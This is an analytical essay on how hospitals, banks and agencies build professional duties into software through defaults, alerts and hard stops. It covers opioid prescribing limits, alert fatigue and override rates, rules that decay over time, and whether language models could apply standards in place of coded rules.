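# Enforcing professional duties through software: when defaults, alerts and hard stops improve conduct and when they displace judgment

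## Professional duties and the ways software can enforce them

A professional duty is an obligation that comes with a professional role. Doctors must prescribe safely, bank staff must report suspicious transactions, and lawyers must check what they file in court. Regulators and courts mostly enforce such duties after the event, through inspections, complaints and lawsuits. Hospitals, banks, insurers and law firms also build duties into the software their staff use, which can intervene earlier, for example while a doctor is typing an order.

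Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke develops a bladder infection. Her doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. The hospital's prescribing software might accept the order, display a warning, hold the order until the doctor gives a reason, or refuse it. The hospital might also have set up its order form for bladder infections with a different antibiotic already selected.

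### The devices, from most freedom to least

A pre-ticked antibiotic is a default, the choice that takes effect unless the user changes it. An alert is a message that warns the user about an action or an omission. The mildest kind appears beside the order, and the doctor can carry on without dismissing it. A soft stop interrupts the work, but the user can dismiss it without anyone else's approval. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, note that most soft stops require only an acknowledgment. Some hospitals also make the doctor give a reason. A hard stop prevents the action, or allows it only if a third party agrees, such as a pharmacist whom the doctor has to call.

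| Device | What the doctor meets | What it takes to order the antibiotic anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A different antibiotic, already ticked | Changing the selection |
| Alert without interruption | A warning beside the order | Nothing further |
| Soft stop | A warning that covers the screen | One click |
| Soft stop with a required reason | The same warning, with a list or a text box | Choosing or typing a reason |
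| Hard stop with an exception | A blocked order | The agreement of a pharmacist or specialist |
| Hard stop without exception | A blocked order | No route within the software |

Trading desks use the same devices under other names. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which imposed a £33.9 million fine on a Citigroup subsidiary, distinguishes "soft" blocks, which a trader can override, from "hard" blocks, which no individual trader can.

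Usage of "hard stop" is looser in medicine. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study of prescribers and administrators, a hard stop is any message the prescriber must respond to before moving on. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software that helps doctors make decisions, counts a message requiring a reason as a soft stop. The second usage is more helpful because it marks the point where the professional can no longer decide alone.

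Real systems often combine these devices. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a message about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The message includes an order that is ticked by default. A doctor who rejects the order must either postpone the message to the next visit or pick a justification from a list, such as a plan to repeat the measurement.

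The freedom a device leaves people is a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. In *Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care*, Harrison and Patel (2020) rank such interventions by influence and put defaults well above information, even though a default forbids nothing. When one health system made generic drugs the default, generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. Harrison and Patel recommend defaults where doctors and patients have only weak preferences and the guidelines clearly favour one option. Outside those conditions, a default could settle many decisions that somebody should have thought about, without anyone feeling overruled.

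An override is a decision to go ahead despite an alert or a soft stop, and it may be right or wrong. The doctor in the example might know that the infection resists the other antibiotics, and might plan to lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood every few days. How far overrides are a bad sign depends on the alert's positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If a warning appears a hundred times and eight of those orders would have endangered a patient, the value is 8%, and a doctor who overrode the other ninety-two was right each time. The high override rates that hospitals report therefore prove little until someone has examined the alerts.

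Poor alerts waste time and can also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts because they receive many that do not matter. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, traced some irrelevant warnings to medicines that patients no longer took. It recommends fewer alerts overall, but hard stops for the most serious interactions and allergies.

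### Why professions leave room for judgment

Professional codes contain both rules and standards, and they give considerable weight to standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, such as no more than seven days' supply of an opioid, while a standard, such as a reasonable supply, leaves the answer to the person handling the case. Software handles rules far more easily, but translating a standard into a rule can distort the duty.

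*Good medical practice*, issued by Britain's regulator of doctors, the General Medical Council, tells doctors that it "isn't a set of rules" and that they must use their judgment to apply it. Even "you must" marks a duty that doctors should meet "or be able to justify why you didn't". American lawyers work under similar terms. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1994), which follow a national model, contain flat prohibitions, but they also use "may" where lawyers have discretion, and rule out discipline for choices within that discretion. The preamble explains that "no worthwhile human activity can be completely defined by legal rules."

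Professional judgment is deciding what a duty requires in a particular case, including when to depart from the usual rule. One argument for it is that cases differ in ways no drafter foresees. In *GPs’ experience of difficult decisions in people with dementia*, an interview study, one family doctor had to start a patient on end-of-life medication out of hours, with no relative available to consult and no protocol that settled the matter. More complete guidance would be of limited help, according to *Bin it or pin it?*, an analysis of ethical guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic. British guidance on consent, for example, is thorough but states that the right amount of information varies from patient to patient, so doctors must still decide how much each patient needs.

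Hard stops also complicate responsibility. Professionals are responsible for the result, and under their codes that responsibility is assessed in context. Missouri's rules, for example, base discipline on the facts as they stood when the lawyer acted, and acknowledge that lawyers often act on incomplete evidence. When a hard stop blocks a doctor, the doctor is still responsible for the patient, but whoever wrote the rule, perhaps a committee three years earlier, has made part of the decision.

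### Why institutions want enforcement anyway

Good professionals have lapses. In May 2022 a trader at a Citigroup subsidiary meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. The error involved no judgment, and the trader would have welcomed a block. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a limit on the total value of an order, which the firm's New York desk already had, would have stopped it. Haste produces the same kind of error less visibly, as when a doctor with a full waiting room may know that two drugs interact but fail to think of it.

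Conflicts of interest are a different problem because the professional may understand the duty but have a reason to neglect it. The Supreme Court of Missouri considers nearly every hard ethical question in legal practice to arise when a lawyer's duties to the client conflict with duties to the legal system, or with the lawyer's wish to make a decent living while behaving ethically. A trader paid by results and an insurer's doctor with a quota of files face similar pressures. Uneven practice is another problem, since each professional in an institution of five hundred may carry out the same duty differently.

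The Missouri rules rely first on understanding and voluntary compliance, then on the opinion of peers and the public, and only when necessary on discipline. Software adds another way to secure compliance by making the rules harder to break.

In medicine, prescribing systems check orders for drug interactions, allergies and dosing errors, and fill in standard quantities. In finance, some programs limit the size and price of orders, while others scan payments for signs of money laundering and pass suspicious ones to an analyst. Some order limits are soft blocks, which staff can dismiss. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists it as good practice for staff to record why they released an order after a soft block and for a supervisor to review those reasons separately.

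In insurance, a program often compares a claim with the insurer's criteria and prepares a denial for a doctor's sign-off. A sign-off is a professional's recorded approval of work that software or someone else has prepared. In law, research and filing tools can check whether a cited case exists and whether a later court has overturned it, but the lawyer who signs the filing is still responsible for it.

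### The case against discretion

This emphasis on judgment may give the professions too much credit. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in their book *Noise* that expert judgments vary far more than the experts' employers suppose. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports an audit that two of them ran at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between the prices underwriters set for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' assessments of identical claims. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%. Judges' sentences also seem to vary widely. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, cites a study in which the average criminal sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years.

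Clients have a serious complaint, because the result depends on which underwriter happens to open the file. A simple formula would at least treat identical files identically. However, the figures measure disagreement, and a rule can remove disagreement by making everyone wrong in the same way. Judging the rule also requires knowing whether experts do better when they depart from it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events. The finding supports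 restricting most judges' discretion, but restricting every judge's would also prevent the good overrides. To keep those, a court would first have to identify the judges who make them, which it could not do under a hard stop because there would be no overrides to study.

A harder case from medicine also involves warfarin. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat in the opening example, doctors can use the CHADS2 score to decide who should take the drug. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. More points mean a higher risk of stroke and a stronger case for treatment. Many doctors know the score but do not follow it. Economists first concluded in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* that measurable differences between patients could not justify most of these departures, and that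 stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

Their later analysis, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It focuses on the bleeding that warfarin causes, which the score does not include. The randomised trials were too small to show which patients bleed because of the drug. In the records of some 112,000 American veterans, though, the patients with most to gain from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding without it. How well the score performs depends on an assumption that nobody can yet check. If the bleeding that warfarin adds is unrelated to its benefit, the score does well and, by the economists' estimates, no doctor does better. If the added bleeding is proportional to the risk a patient already has, following the score directs the drug towards the people it harms most. The score can then do worse than treating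 patients at random, and more than 90% of doctors do better than it does.

The doctors do better than the score under only one of the two assumptions, so this result does not vindicate clinical instinct. But a hospital that had turned the score into a hard stop because of the earlier paper would have been treating patients according to the other assumption, probably without knowing that it had made one. More generally, the economist Charles Manski argues in VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* that no welfare analysis supports the common belief that following guidelines serves patients better than leaving clinicians to decide.

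### How to tell that a duty has been hollowed out

Software can make professionals follow a rule more often but fulfill the duty behind it less well. This can happen in several ways, and each requires different evidence.

The tool may displace a judgment that would have been better. Overall averages can hide this because most orders would have been the same without the tool, so the cases that matter are those in which it changed the decision. To test a hard stop on prescribing warfarin with an interacting antibiotic, a hospital could randomly assign the stop to some doctors, then compare bleeds and untreated infections between those with and without it. Software can also displace judgment without blocking an order. Automation bias is following a system's output, or lack of output, when other evidence should have led to a different decision. A doctor who relies on interaction warnings may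 take the absence of one as proof that a combination is safe.

Conduct or skill may also decline when the tool is no longer available, such as when a system crashes or a doctor moves to another hospital. Measuring this requires data from before the tool was introduced and after it was withdrawn, preferably with a comparison group of colleagues who never had it. If prescribing returns to its old level, staff learned nothing lasting from the tool. A drop below that level suggests deskilling, which means losing an ability by relying on a tool to do the task.

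False assurance occurs when a record or control makes people believe a professional met a duty that nobody met. It is harder to catch because the evidence people would normally consult is what misleads them. The Citigroup trader's mistaken order set off 711 alerts, 646 of them soft blocks, in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The software let traders override the soft blocks without reading the rest. On paper, the trader had received hundreds of warnings and decided to proceed. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the pop-ups were of limited use as a control because traders could click through them so easily. Professionals can have their own reasons to want such a record. VoxEU notes that a clinician facing a malpractice claim may offer adherence to a guideline as evidence of due diligence. The only reliable way to detect false assurance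 is to compare the record with something the software did not produce, such as a second reviewer's reading of the same files or a patient's own account of what the doctor checked.

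## Turning a duty into a rule that a program can apply

Software can enforce a duty only after someone has restated it as a test on the data the software holds. Doctors who prescribe opioids, for example, have to relieve serious pain without causing or worsening an addiction, and no field in a medical record shows whether a prescription does that. Whoever builds the check has to use something the record does show, such as how many days the tablets will last. They then have to set a limit, list the exceptions, decide what happens when information is missing, and keep the rule up to date. Each of these choices changes the duty, sometimes substantially.

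### Why rules are attractive and who ends up writing them

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the choice between the two largely in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use because people have to work out what a standard requires each time they act, and so does anyone who later judges their conduct. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, since they can find out what it requires at less cost.

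High volume favours a rule only when the rule's additional errors cost less per decision than the rule saves. Suppose a hospital spends $50,000 turning "a reasonable supply" of opioids into a fixed limit, and the limit saves $2 of a doctor's time per prescription. Without additional errors, the hospital recovers its money after 25,000 prescriptions. But if the limit is wrong for one more patient in 500 than doctors' own decisions would be, and each error costs $1,500 in extra visits and untreated pain, the errors cost $3 per prescription. The hospital then loses $1 on every prescription and never recovers the $50,000.

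Software makes rules almost free to apply, and this saving can influence which policies an institution adopts. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automated decisions in American government, reports that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. The cost of coding those policies outweighed whatever good reasons the officials may have had for wanting them.

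Programmers also make policy without meaning to. Kenneth Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance*, on the risk software of financial firms, argues that programmers have to choose an interpretation of a legal requirement when they code it. Caroline Bradley pointed out in a 2009 review for Jotwell that this can undo a regulator's deliberate decision to issue principles, because the code turns them into rules. The firm's managers may not fully understand the change, and the regulator may never see it.

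According to Citron, programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied public health insurance to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits found in neither federal nor state law. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but hundreds of thousands of errors still got through. Although a caseworker has less standing to object than a doctor does, the errors came from translating written rules into code, which hospitals and banks also have to do.

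Pairing a programmer with someone trained in law does not ensure that the program applies the law correctly. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The text covered debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and a correct tool had to assess each kind separately. Only two tools did, one from each type of team. Some of the law students understood the law well but drew up outlines or flowcharts with gaps, which their partners filled by guessing.

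The text also contained a standard that lets borrowers escape student debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". None of the teams without a lawyer recognised the phrase as ambiguous, and most asked users whether it applied to them. The lawyers saw the ambiguity, but five of the six teams with a lawyer made the standard stricter so that a computer could apply it. Several replaced a judicial test about a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people above that line. The participants were students with a few hours to work, and professional developers would have tested more. But the lawyers understood the standard and narrowed it because they believed that code needed a sharp boundary.

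### Choosing a measure and drawing the line

Most opioid rules measure either how long a prescription will last or how strong the daily dose is. Duration depends on how the doctor words the instructions. If a surgeon prescribes 30 tablets, one or two every four to six hours as needed, a patient who takes the maximum of twelve a day will finish them in two and a half days, while one who takes four a day will finish them in seven and a half. The same bottle can therefore pass or fail a seven-day limit. A surgeon who wants to supply more tablets can stay within the limit by allowing a higher daily dose, although the limit is not meant to encourage higher doses.

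Clinicians compare daily doses of different opioids by converting them into morphine milligram equivalents. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the conversion factors. Oxycodone's is 1.5, so 60 milligrams a day counts as 90. The total leaves out much of what a careful doctor would consider, such as whether the patient also takes sedatives or has taken the same dose for ten years without trouble.

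The risk of an overdose rises gradually with the dose, but a limit of 90 makes a dose of 89 acceptable and a dose of 91 a violation. In return, doctors know exactly what is allowed. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is fixed in advance, and a rule could set a different quantity for every operation. A program would apply 300 limits as easily as one, so the simplicity of a single seven-day limit helps only the people who have to draft and remember it.

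### Exceptions and gaps in the data

A program can apply only the exceptions that somebody has written into it. Citron describes medical claims systems that paid for ten services when twelve were requested, because policy generally allowed ten. The policy permitted more in exceptional circumstances, but the software did not check for any, so the provider had to ask for a review afterwards. In Florida's benefits system, by contrast, a caseworker interviewed the applicant, decided whether the family faced a "hardship" that justified extending its payments, and entered the answer. The software handled the remaining steps. This approach requires an interview each time, but a person still applies the standard.

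Citron recommends against automating decisions when people can raise circumstances that nobody could anticipate, or when the law provides that an official "may" act. Professional codes contain many provisions like these. In finance, *Compliance Personnel*, an essay on automated compliance, raises the concern that automation may weaken duties such as fair dealing and suitability (recommending investments that fit the client).

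A program needs an instruction for handling missing data, which a written rule can leave out. Many opioid limits apply only to patients who have not recently taken opioids. If a hospital's records show no earlier prescription, the patient may never have had one, or may have had several from a hospital in another state. The software can treat the blank as "no" and apply the limit, treat it as "unknown" and let the order through, or make the doctor find out, and this choice affects who bears the risk.

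Public benefits systems have wrongly granted and wrongly cancelled benefits because the way their software treated an empty field became the policy. In Texas, Citron reports, the software granted benefits to people whose identity numbers nobody had verified, contrary to federal policy. In California, according to a class action, another system cancelled health coverage for more than 5,000 people because they had no annual review on file, although no law required them to have one.

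### How advice about opioids hardened into limits

In March 2016 the CDC published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It was voluntary, was addressed mainly to primary care doctors, and excluded cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. The CDC advised doctors to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a patient's dose to 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 or "carefully justify" doing so. For acute pain, it advised that three days of opioids or less would "often be sufficient" and that more than seven would "rarely be needed".

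Those phrases left room for judgment, because "often" and "rarely" described a typical patient without ruling out the others. Lawmakers wrote the numbers into law without the adverbs. Massachusetts enacted a seven-day limit on first prescriptions the same month, and *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts 31 states with limiting laws within about five years. Insurers also adopted limits. From 2019 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, had its drug plans block first prescriptions of more than seven days at the pharmacy unless the plan approved an exception. At 90 morphine equivalents, the pharmacist had to consult the prescriber before dispensing.

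The dose advice also lost a less obvious distinction, between raising a dose and continuing one. The CDC had written about *increasing* a dose to 90, but a program that adds up a patient's current prescriptions measures only the total. A patient who had taken 120 for years therefore looked the same as one whose doctor had just raised the dose. For some patients, advice about increasing a dose became an order to reduce it.

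North Carolina's 2017 law limited first opioid prescriptions to five days for acute pain and seven after surgery. Doctors could write a second prescription of any length. The law did not specify how to monitor or enforce the limits, so hospitals decided that for themselves. Between June 2019 and February 2020, researchers interviewed 14 administrators and 38 prescribers about the results.

Some systems displayed a warning or a link to the law, some filled in a quantity, and some refused any prescription above the limit. Administrators tended to call all of these "alerts" or "reminders". One said that an alert helped doctors remember the law, and in the same answer said that doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that". An administrator who thinks of a hard stop as a reminder is unlikely to set up a way around it for unusual patients. The researchers found that doctors could not adjust the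 limits to a patient or get a question answered while prescribing. Two years after the law passed, many prescribers were still asking how it treated refills.

One hospital's software set the default prescription for acute pain at three days, although the law allowed five. Whoever chose three days may have meant it as a cautious starting point, but one prescriber there had believed for some time that it was the legal limit, and learned otherwise only during an interview.

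Other prescribers had to tick yes or no to whether they were complying with the law before they could finish the order. This creates a record of compliance, but the record shows only that the doctor clicked. One prescriber said that clinicians are "so trained to click through things" that they miss important messages. Others liked these features, which let people who seldom prescribe opioids stop worrying about the details of the law. Some said the interruption gave them a moment to think.

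In April 2019, the CDC warned that others were misapplying the guideline by turning its dose advice into hard limits, cutting patients off opioids abruptly, and extending it to people it had never covered, such as those in active cancer treatment or a sickle cell crisis. The people who wrote the guideline made the same complaint in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and pointed out that the dose recommendation did not call for taking existing patients off high doses.

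The revised guideline of November 2022 removed the numerical ceilings from its recommendations and discussed doses in the supporting text instead. For acute pain, it advised prescribing no more opioids than the patient would need for the expected duration of pain severe enough to require them. The CDC had returned to a standard, but it could not repeal state laws, and limits in hospital software remained until someone removed them.

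### What the limits achieved

*Opioid Prescribing in the United States Before and After the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2016 Opioid Guideline* (Bohnert, Guy and Losby, 2018) found that high-dose opioid prescriptions were already declining before the guideline's release in March 2016 and that the monthly decline more than doubled afterwards. Much of this later decline happened while the guideline was still only advice in most places, which suggests that doctors respond to a standard when they trust its source. But states were beginning to legislate at the same time, so national figures cannot separate the guideline's effect from that of legislation.

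Better evidence for limits on first prescriptions comes from a health system with practices in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. When New Jersey introduced a five-day limit, the system added an alert for its doctors there and not in Pennsylvania, which served as a comparison. Lowenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a State Opioid Prescribing Limit and Electronic Medical Record Alert on Opioid Prescriptions*, report that the total dose in a new prescription fell by about 22% more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania. They found no significant increase in refills, telephone calls or visits, which would probably have been the first signs of untreated pain. Having fewer leftover tablets at home is a real benefit, even though the study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the alert.

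It is much less clear whether limits save lives. The North Carolina researchers note that overdose deaths fell in 2018 but rose again in 2019 and 2020 in many states, including their own. By then most deaths involved illicitly made fentanyl, which prescribing rules do not cover.

The harms are most serious for patients already taking high doses. Agnoli and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids*, followed about 114,000 people on stable higher doses. After doctors reduced the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among those whose dose stayed the same. Mental health crises were about twice as common. The study did not examine why doctors reduced doses. They may have done so for patients who were already in difficulty, which would exaggerate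 the effect. Even so, a program that pushes every patient below 90 would reduce many patients' doses without anyone weighing the risk for each of them.

The duration limit and the dose ceiling came from the same guideline, but only the duration limit is a reasonable candidate for software. It applies to first prescriptions, when most patients need few tablets, and a doctor can write a second prescription if the limit is wrong. The dose ceiling was a poor candidate from the start, because it applied to existing doses in patients who differ enormously, and a mistake can be hard to undo. The guideline's original wording already indicated why, since it referred to dose increases and let doctors justify exceptions.

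### How rules decay

A rule that is sound when written can also go wrong later. The CDC's factor for converting hydromorphone, a strong opioid, to morphine equivalents rose from 4 in 2016 to 5 in 2022. A patient taking 20 milligrams a day therefore went from 80 morphine milligram equivalents to 100, crossing a limit of 90 on the same dose. A hospital that kept the old factor would be using an outdated estimate, but if it updated the factor without reconsidering the limit, it would start flagging patients whose treatment had not changed.

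Hospitals often discover such problems late, if at all. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts used at Mayo Clinic hospitals in the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of the alerts examined accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

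The most frequent alert reminded staff to check which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. Pharmacists and doctors share that job, and the alert appeared when doctors opened the task before pharmacists had done their part. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and 99% of the time nobody acted on it. Checking a patient's medicines is a good idea, but the designers had assumed an order of work that the hospital did not follow.

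Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It checked the patient's list of existing diagnoses but not the reason for admission, so an old entry for depression could trigger it for someone admitted with a broken hip. A third required complete blood transfusion records before staff were able to complete them.

Infection-control administrators originally used one alert to find patients under the wrong isolation precautions. A later change made it interrupt nurses and other staff too. In April 2023 overrides rose steeply, mostly at one site, until this alert accounted for almost a tenth of all overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to its code. But around that time the hospitals had stopped requiring masks for everyone and begun requiring them only around high-risk patients. Many of the bedside nurses at the site were new, and they considered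 the surveillance somebody else's job. When Al Wahsh and colleagues took the alert to a panel of more than thirty experts, the panel was unfamiliar with it. They recommended sending it silently to the infection-control administrators, who had found it useful originally.

### What upkeep requires

Each rule needs an owner, ideally a clinician who understands its purpose and is accountable for it. At Mayo, whoever proposed an alert had to report on it within three months of its launch, but it was unclear who was responsible on the clinical side after that. Training users does not remove the need for an owner. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) reviewed research on nurses' digital work and concluded that individual skill could not make up for unclear accountability.

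Rules also need a review date, but an early review is not enough. The isolation alert might well have passed one, because the event that broke it came later. It makes sense to tie reviews to events as well as to the calendar, so that when the hospital adopts a new masking policy or the CDC revises a guideline, someone looks for every rule that depends on the old one. That is possible only if the hospital has recorded where each rule came from, which is easier to do when the rule is written than five years later.

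Hospitals can use override logs to find alerts that need review, but the logs alone are not enough to decide what to do about them. Staff dismissed the suicide alert 98% of the time, but they also accepted or acknowledged it about 2,700 times in six months. Before retiring the alert, a hospital would want to know what happened to the patients in those cases, and whether a better trigger would have found them with fewer interruptions.

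Logs can also mislead when people work around the system. Colorado took two years to correct the rule that excluded women with cancer, despite newspaper coverage. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right answers from the software, and officials published almost 6,000 pages of workarounds. The records would therefore have shown correct decisions based on false facts. Citron proposes that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and the exact rule behind every small decision, which would at least let an investigator find the faulty rule.

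Finally, somebody must have the power to retire a rule. At Mayo, the experts attributed four of the eight most consistently overridden alerts to regulatory requirements. A hospital committee can redesign such an alert but may not feel free to remove it, even if staff dismiss it nearly every time. The regulator probably never sees the overrides. Unless the two share what they know, the alert will stay in place even when it no longer serves a purpose.

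### Whether language models make the rule unnecessary

Much of the work of compressing a standard into something a simple program can apply might be unnecessary if a machine could apply the standard itself. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made an early version of this argument in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They predicted that lawmakers would state a broad goal and software would convert it into "microdirectives", instructions that fit one person's situation and reach that person before they act. Drivers would see a speed limit suited to the road and the weather at that moment. By the same logic, a surgeon would see the number of tablets to prescribe for a particular patient. Everyone would have the certainty of a rule with the fit of a standard, and Kaplow's trade-off would disappear.

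Casey and Niblett had in mind systems that predict outcomes from data, which need a goal precise enough to calculate with. "Relieve pain without causing addiction" does not specify how many days of pain are worth enduring to prevent one addiction. Somebody has to choose that number, and the choice is a value judgment whoever makes it. The data can also fall short, as in the warfarin research, where researchers could not tell from the records which patients bled because of the drug.

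Zodi and Bodig, in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law* (2025), distinguish law that people write as code from law that systems apply by prediction. A language model can apply a standard written in plain words without anyone first turning it into code. It can also read the parts of a record that a threshold ignores, such as a surgeon's note that the patient is a cancer survivor with nerve damage, or a letter listing the opioids another hospital supplied. Many of the failures with exceptions and missing data arose because the relevant fact was in prose and the program could read only data fields. Language models are a real advance in those cases.

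Experiments on judging suggest how models apply the standard itself. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did the reverse. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

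Anyone troubled by how much experts' decisions vary will welcome this result. But the experiments had a correct legal answer to score decisions against, whereas a standard such as "a reasonable supply" exists largely because nobody could write the correct answer down. A model that is excellent at following the law as stated may be less good at noticing when a case calls for something else. The score doesn't show whether the judges' departures from the legal answer were errors or, in some cases, judgment.

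A model's consistency also depends on how it is set up. Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation changed with the wording of the prompt, the method of extracting an answer, and the choice of model. Newer models may be steadier. But a hospital using one to apply the CDC's 2022 standard would still have to write a prompt, choose which records to supply, decide how doubtful a prescription must look before the software blocks it, and specify what happens when records are incomplete. Setting a seven-day limit involved the same choices, and a programmer who makes them could still be making policy.

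A model might be harder to maintain than coded rules. Citron could identify Colorado's incorrect rules because the system's release notes listed each correction. If a model applies "no more than needed" too strictly, there is no faulty line of code to find, and its explanation for a decision may not reveal what caused it. The error would appear only as a pattern across thousands of prescriptions. When the supplier replaces the model, the rule applied in practice could change at every hospital that uses it, even though no hospital has edited anything.

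For now, a narrower and more promising use of a model is to find exceptions to a rule. A hospital could keep a simple limit on first opioid prescriptions and have a model read the notes for reasons to make an exception, leaving the quantity to the doctor. It could first run the model for three months without letting it affect prescriptions, and have pharmacists review every case where the model and the limit gave different answers, without telling them which answer was the model's. If the pharmacists mostly agreed with the model's answers, the hospital would have grounds for letting it lift the limit. It would also have a list of exceptions missing from the rule.

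## Alerts that the user can dismiss

Most rules in hospital software produce alerts that a doctor or nurse can dismiss. This lets someone who knows the patient overrule a warning that does not fit, but the warning works only if people read it.

### From trigger to response

The University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital uses a common kind of allergy alert. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks whether the patient's record lists an allergy to that drug or a related one. For example, an order for codeine can trigger an alert if the record lists an allergy to morphine. The alert is a soft stop, so the doctor has to either accept it or override it by choosing a reason from a list. The software logs the response.

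Allergy alerts depend heavily on what staff enter in the record, and staff often enter side effects as allergies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined a hospital's allergy alerts for 2023. Nausea and vomiting, which are not allergic reactions, made up about 31% of the reactions listed in the overridden alerts. Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug named in the patient's allergy list.

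The timing of an alert also matters. Until 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used its own software, which displayed medication alerts while the doctor was entering the order. The hospital then moved to a commercial system that displayed them when the doctor signed the order, after the decision. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and doctors overrode some types more often. But the hospital also lost years of adjustments that had removed unhelpful alerts, so the later timing may explain only a small part of the change.

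### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, of which five would endanger a patient. A rule flags four of the five, so its sensitivity (the share of dangerous orders it detects) is 80%. It also flags 96 of the 995 safe orders, a false alarm rate of just under 10%.

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| No alert | 1 | 899 | 900 |
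| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Four of the 100 alerts matter, so the positive predictive value is 4%. If *p* is the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Few of the alerts are correct, mainly because dangerous orders are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 orders were dangerous instead of five, the same rule would flag 40 of them along with about 92 safe ones, and 30% of its alerts would be correct. With only five dangerous orders, a rule that flagged all of them would still raise the share of correct alerts to only 5%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2% would help more, because the rule would then produce about 24 alerts, of which four, or 17%, would be correct.

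If four of 100 alerts flag dangerous orders, a doctor who dismisses them all will be right 96 times. Obeying them all would prevent the four dangerous orders but change 96 safe ones, sometimes to a drug that works less well. Reading every alert properly is better than either, but at a minute each, it would take 25 minutes to find each dangerous order. That is well worth the time to prevent a fatal bleed, but probably not to prevent a mild rash. Because the doctor has to read the alerts while patients are waiting, he or she will be tempted to judge them at a glance.

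Experience then strengthens the habit of dismissing alerts. If 4% of alerts are real, a doctor who receives 20 in a month has a 44% chance that none of them is. Even dismissing a real one usually has no visible consequence. If one dangerous order in ten injures the patient, a doctor who dismisses everything will cause an injury about once in 250 dismissals, and may never connect the two. The doctor learns from the other 249 that clicking through is safe. Each of those dismissals may have been reasonable, but together they make the doctor more likely to miss the alert that matters, because it looks like all the others.

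### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Recent figures are mostly near the top of that range or above it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists rates of 91%, 94% and 96% from other recent work, and reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. In Birmingham, doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts.

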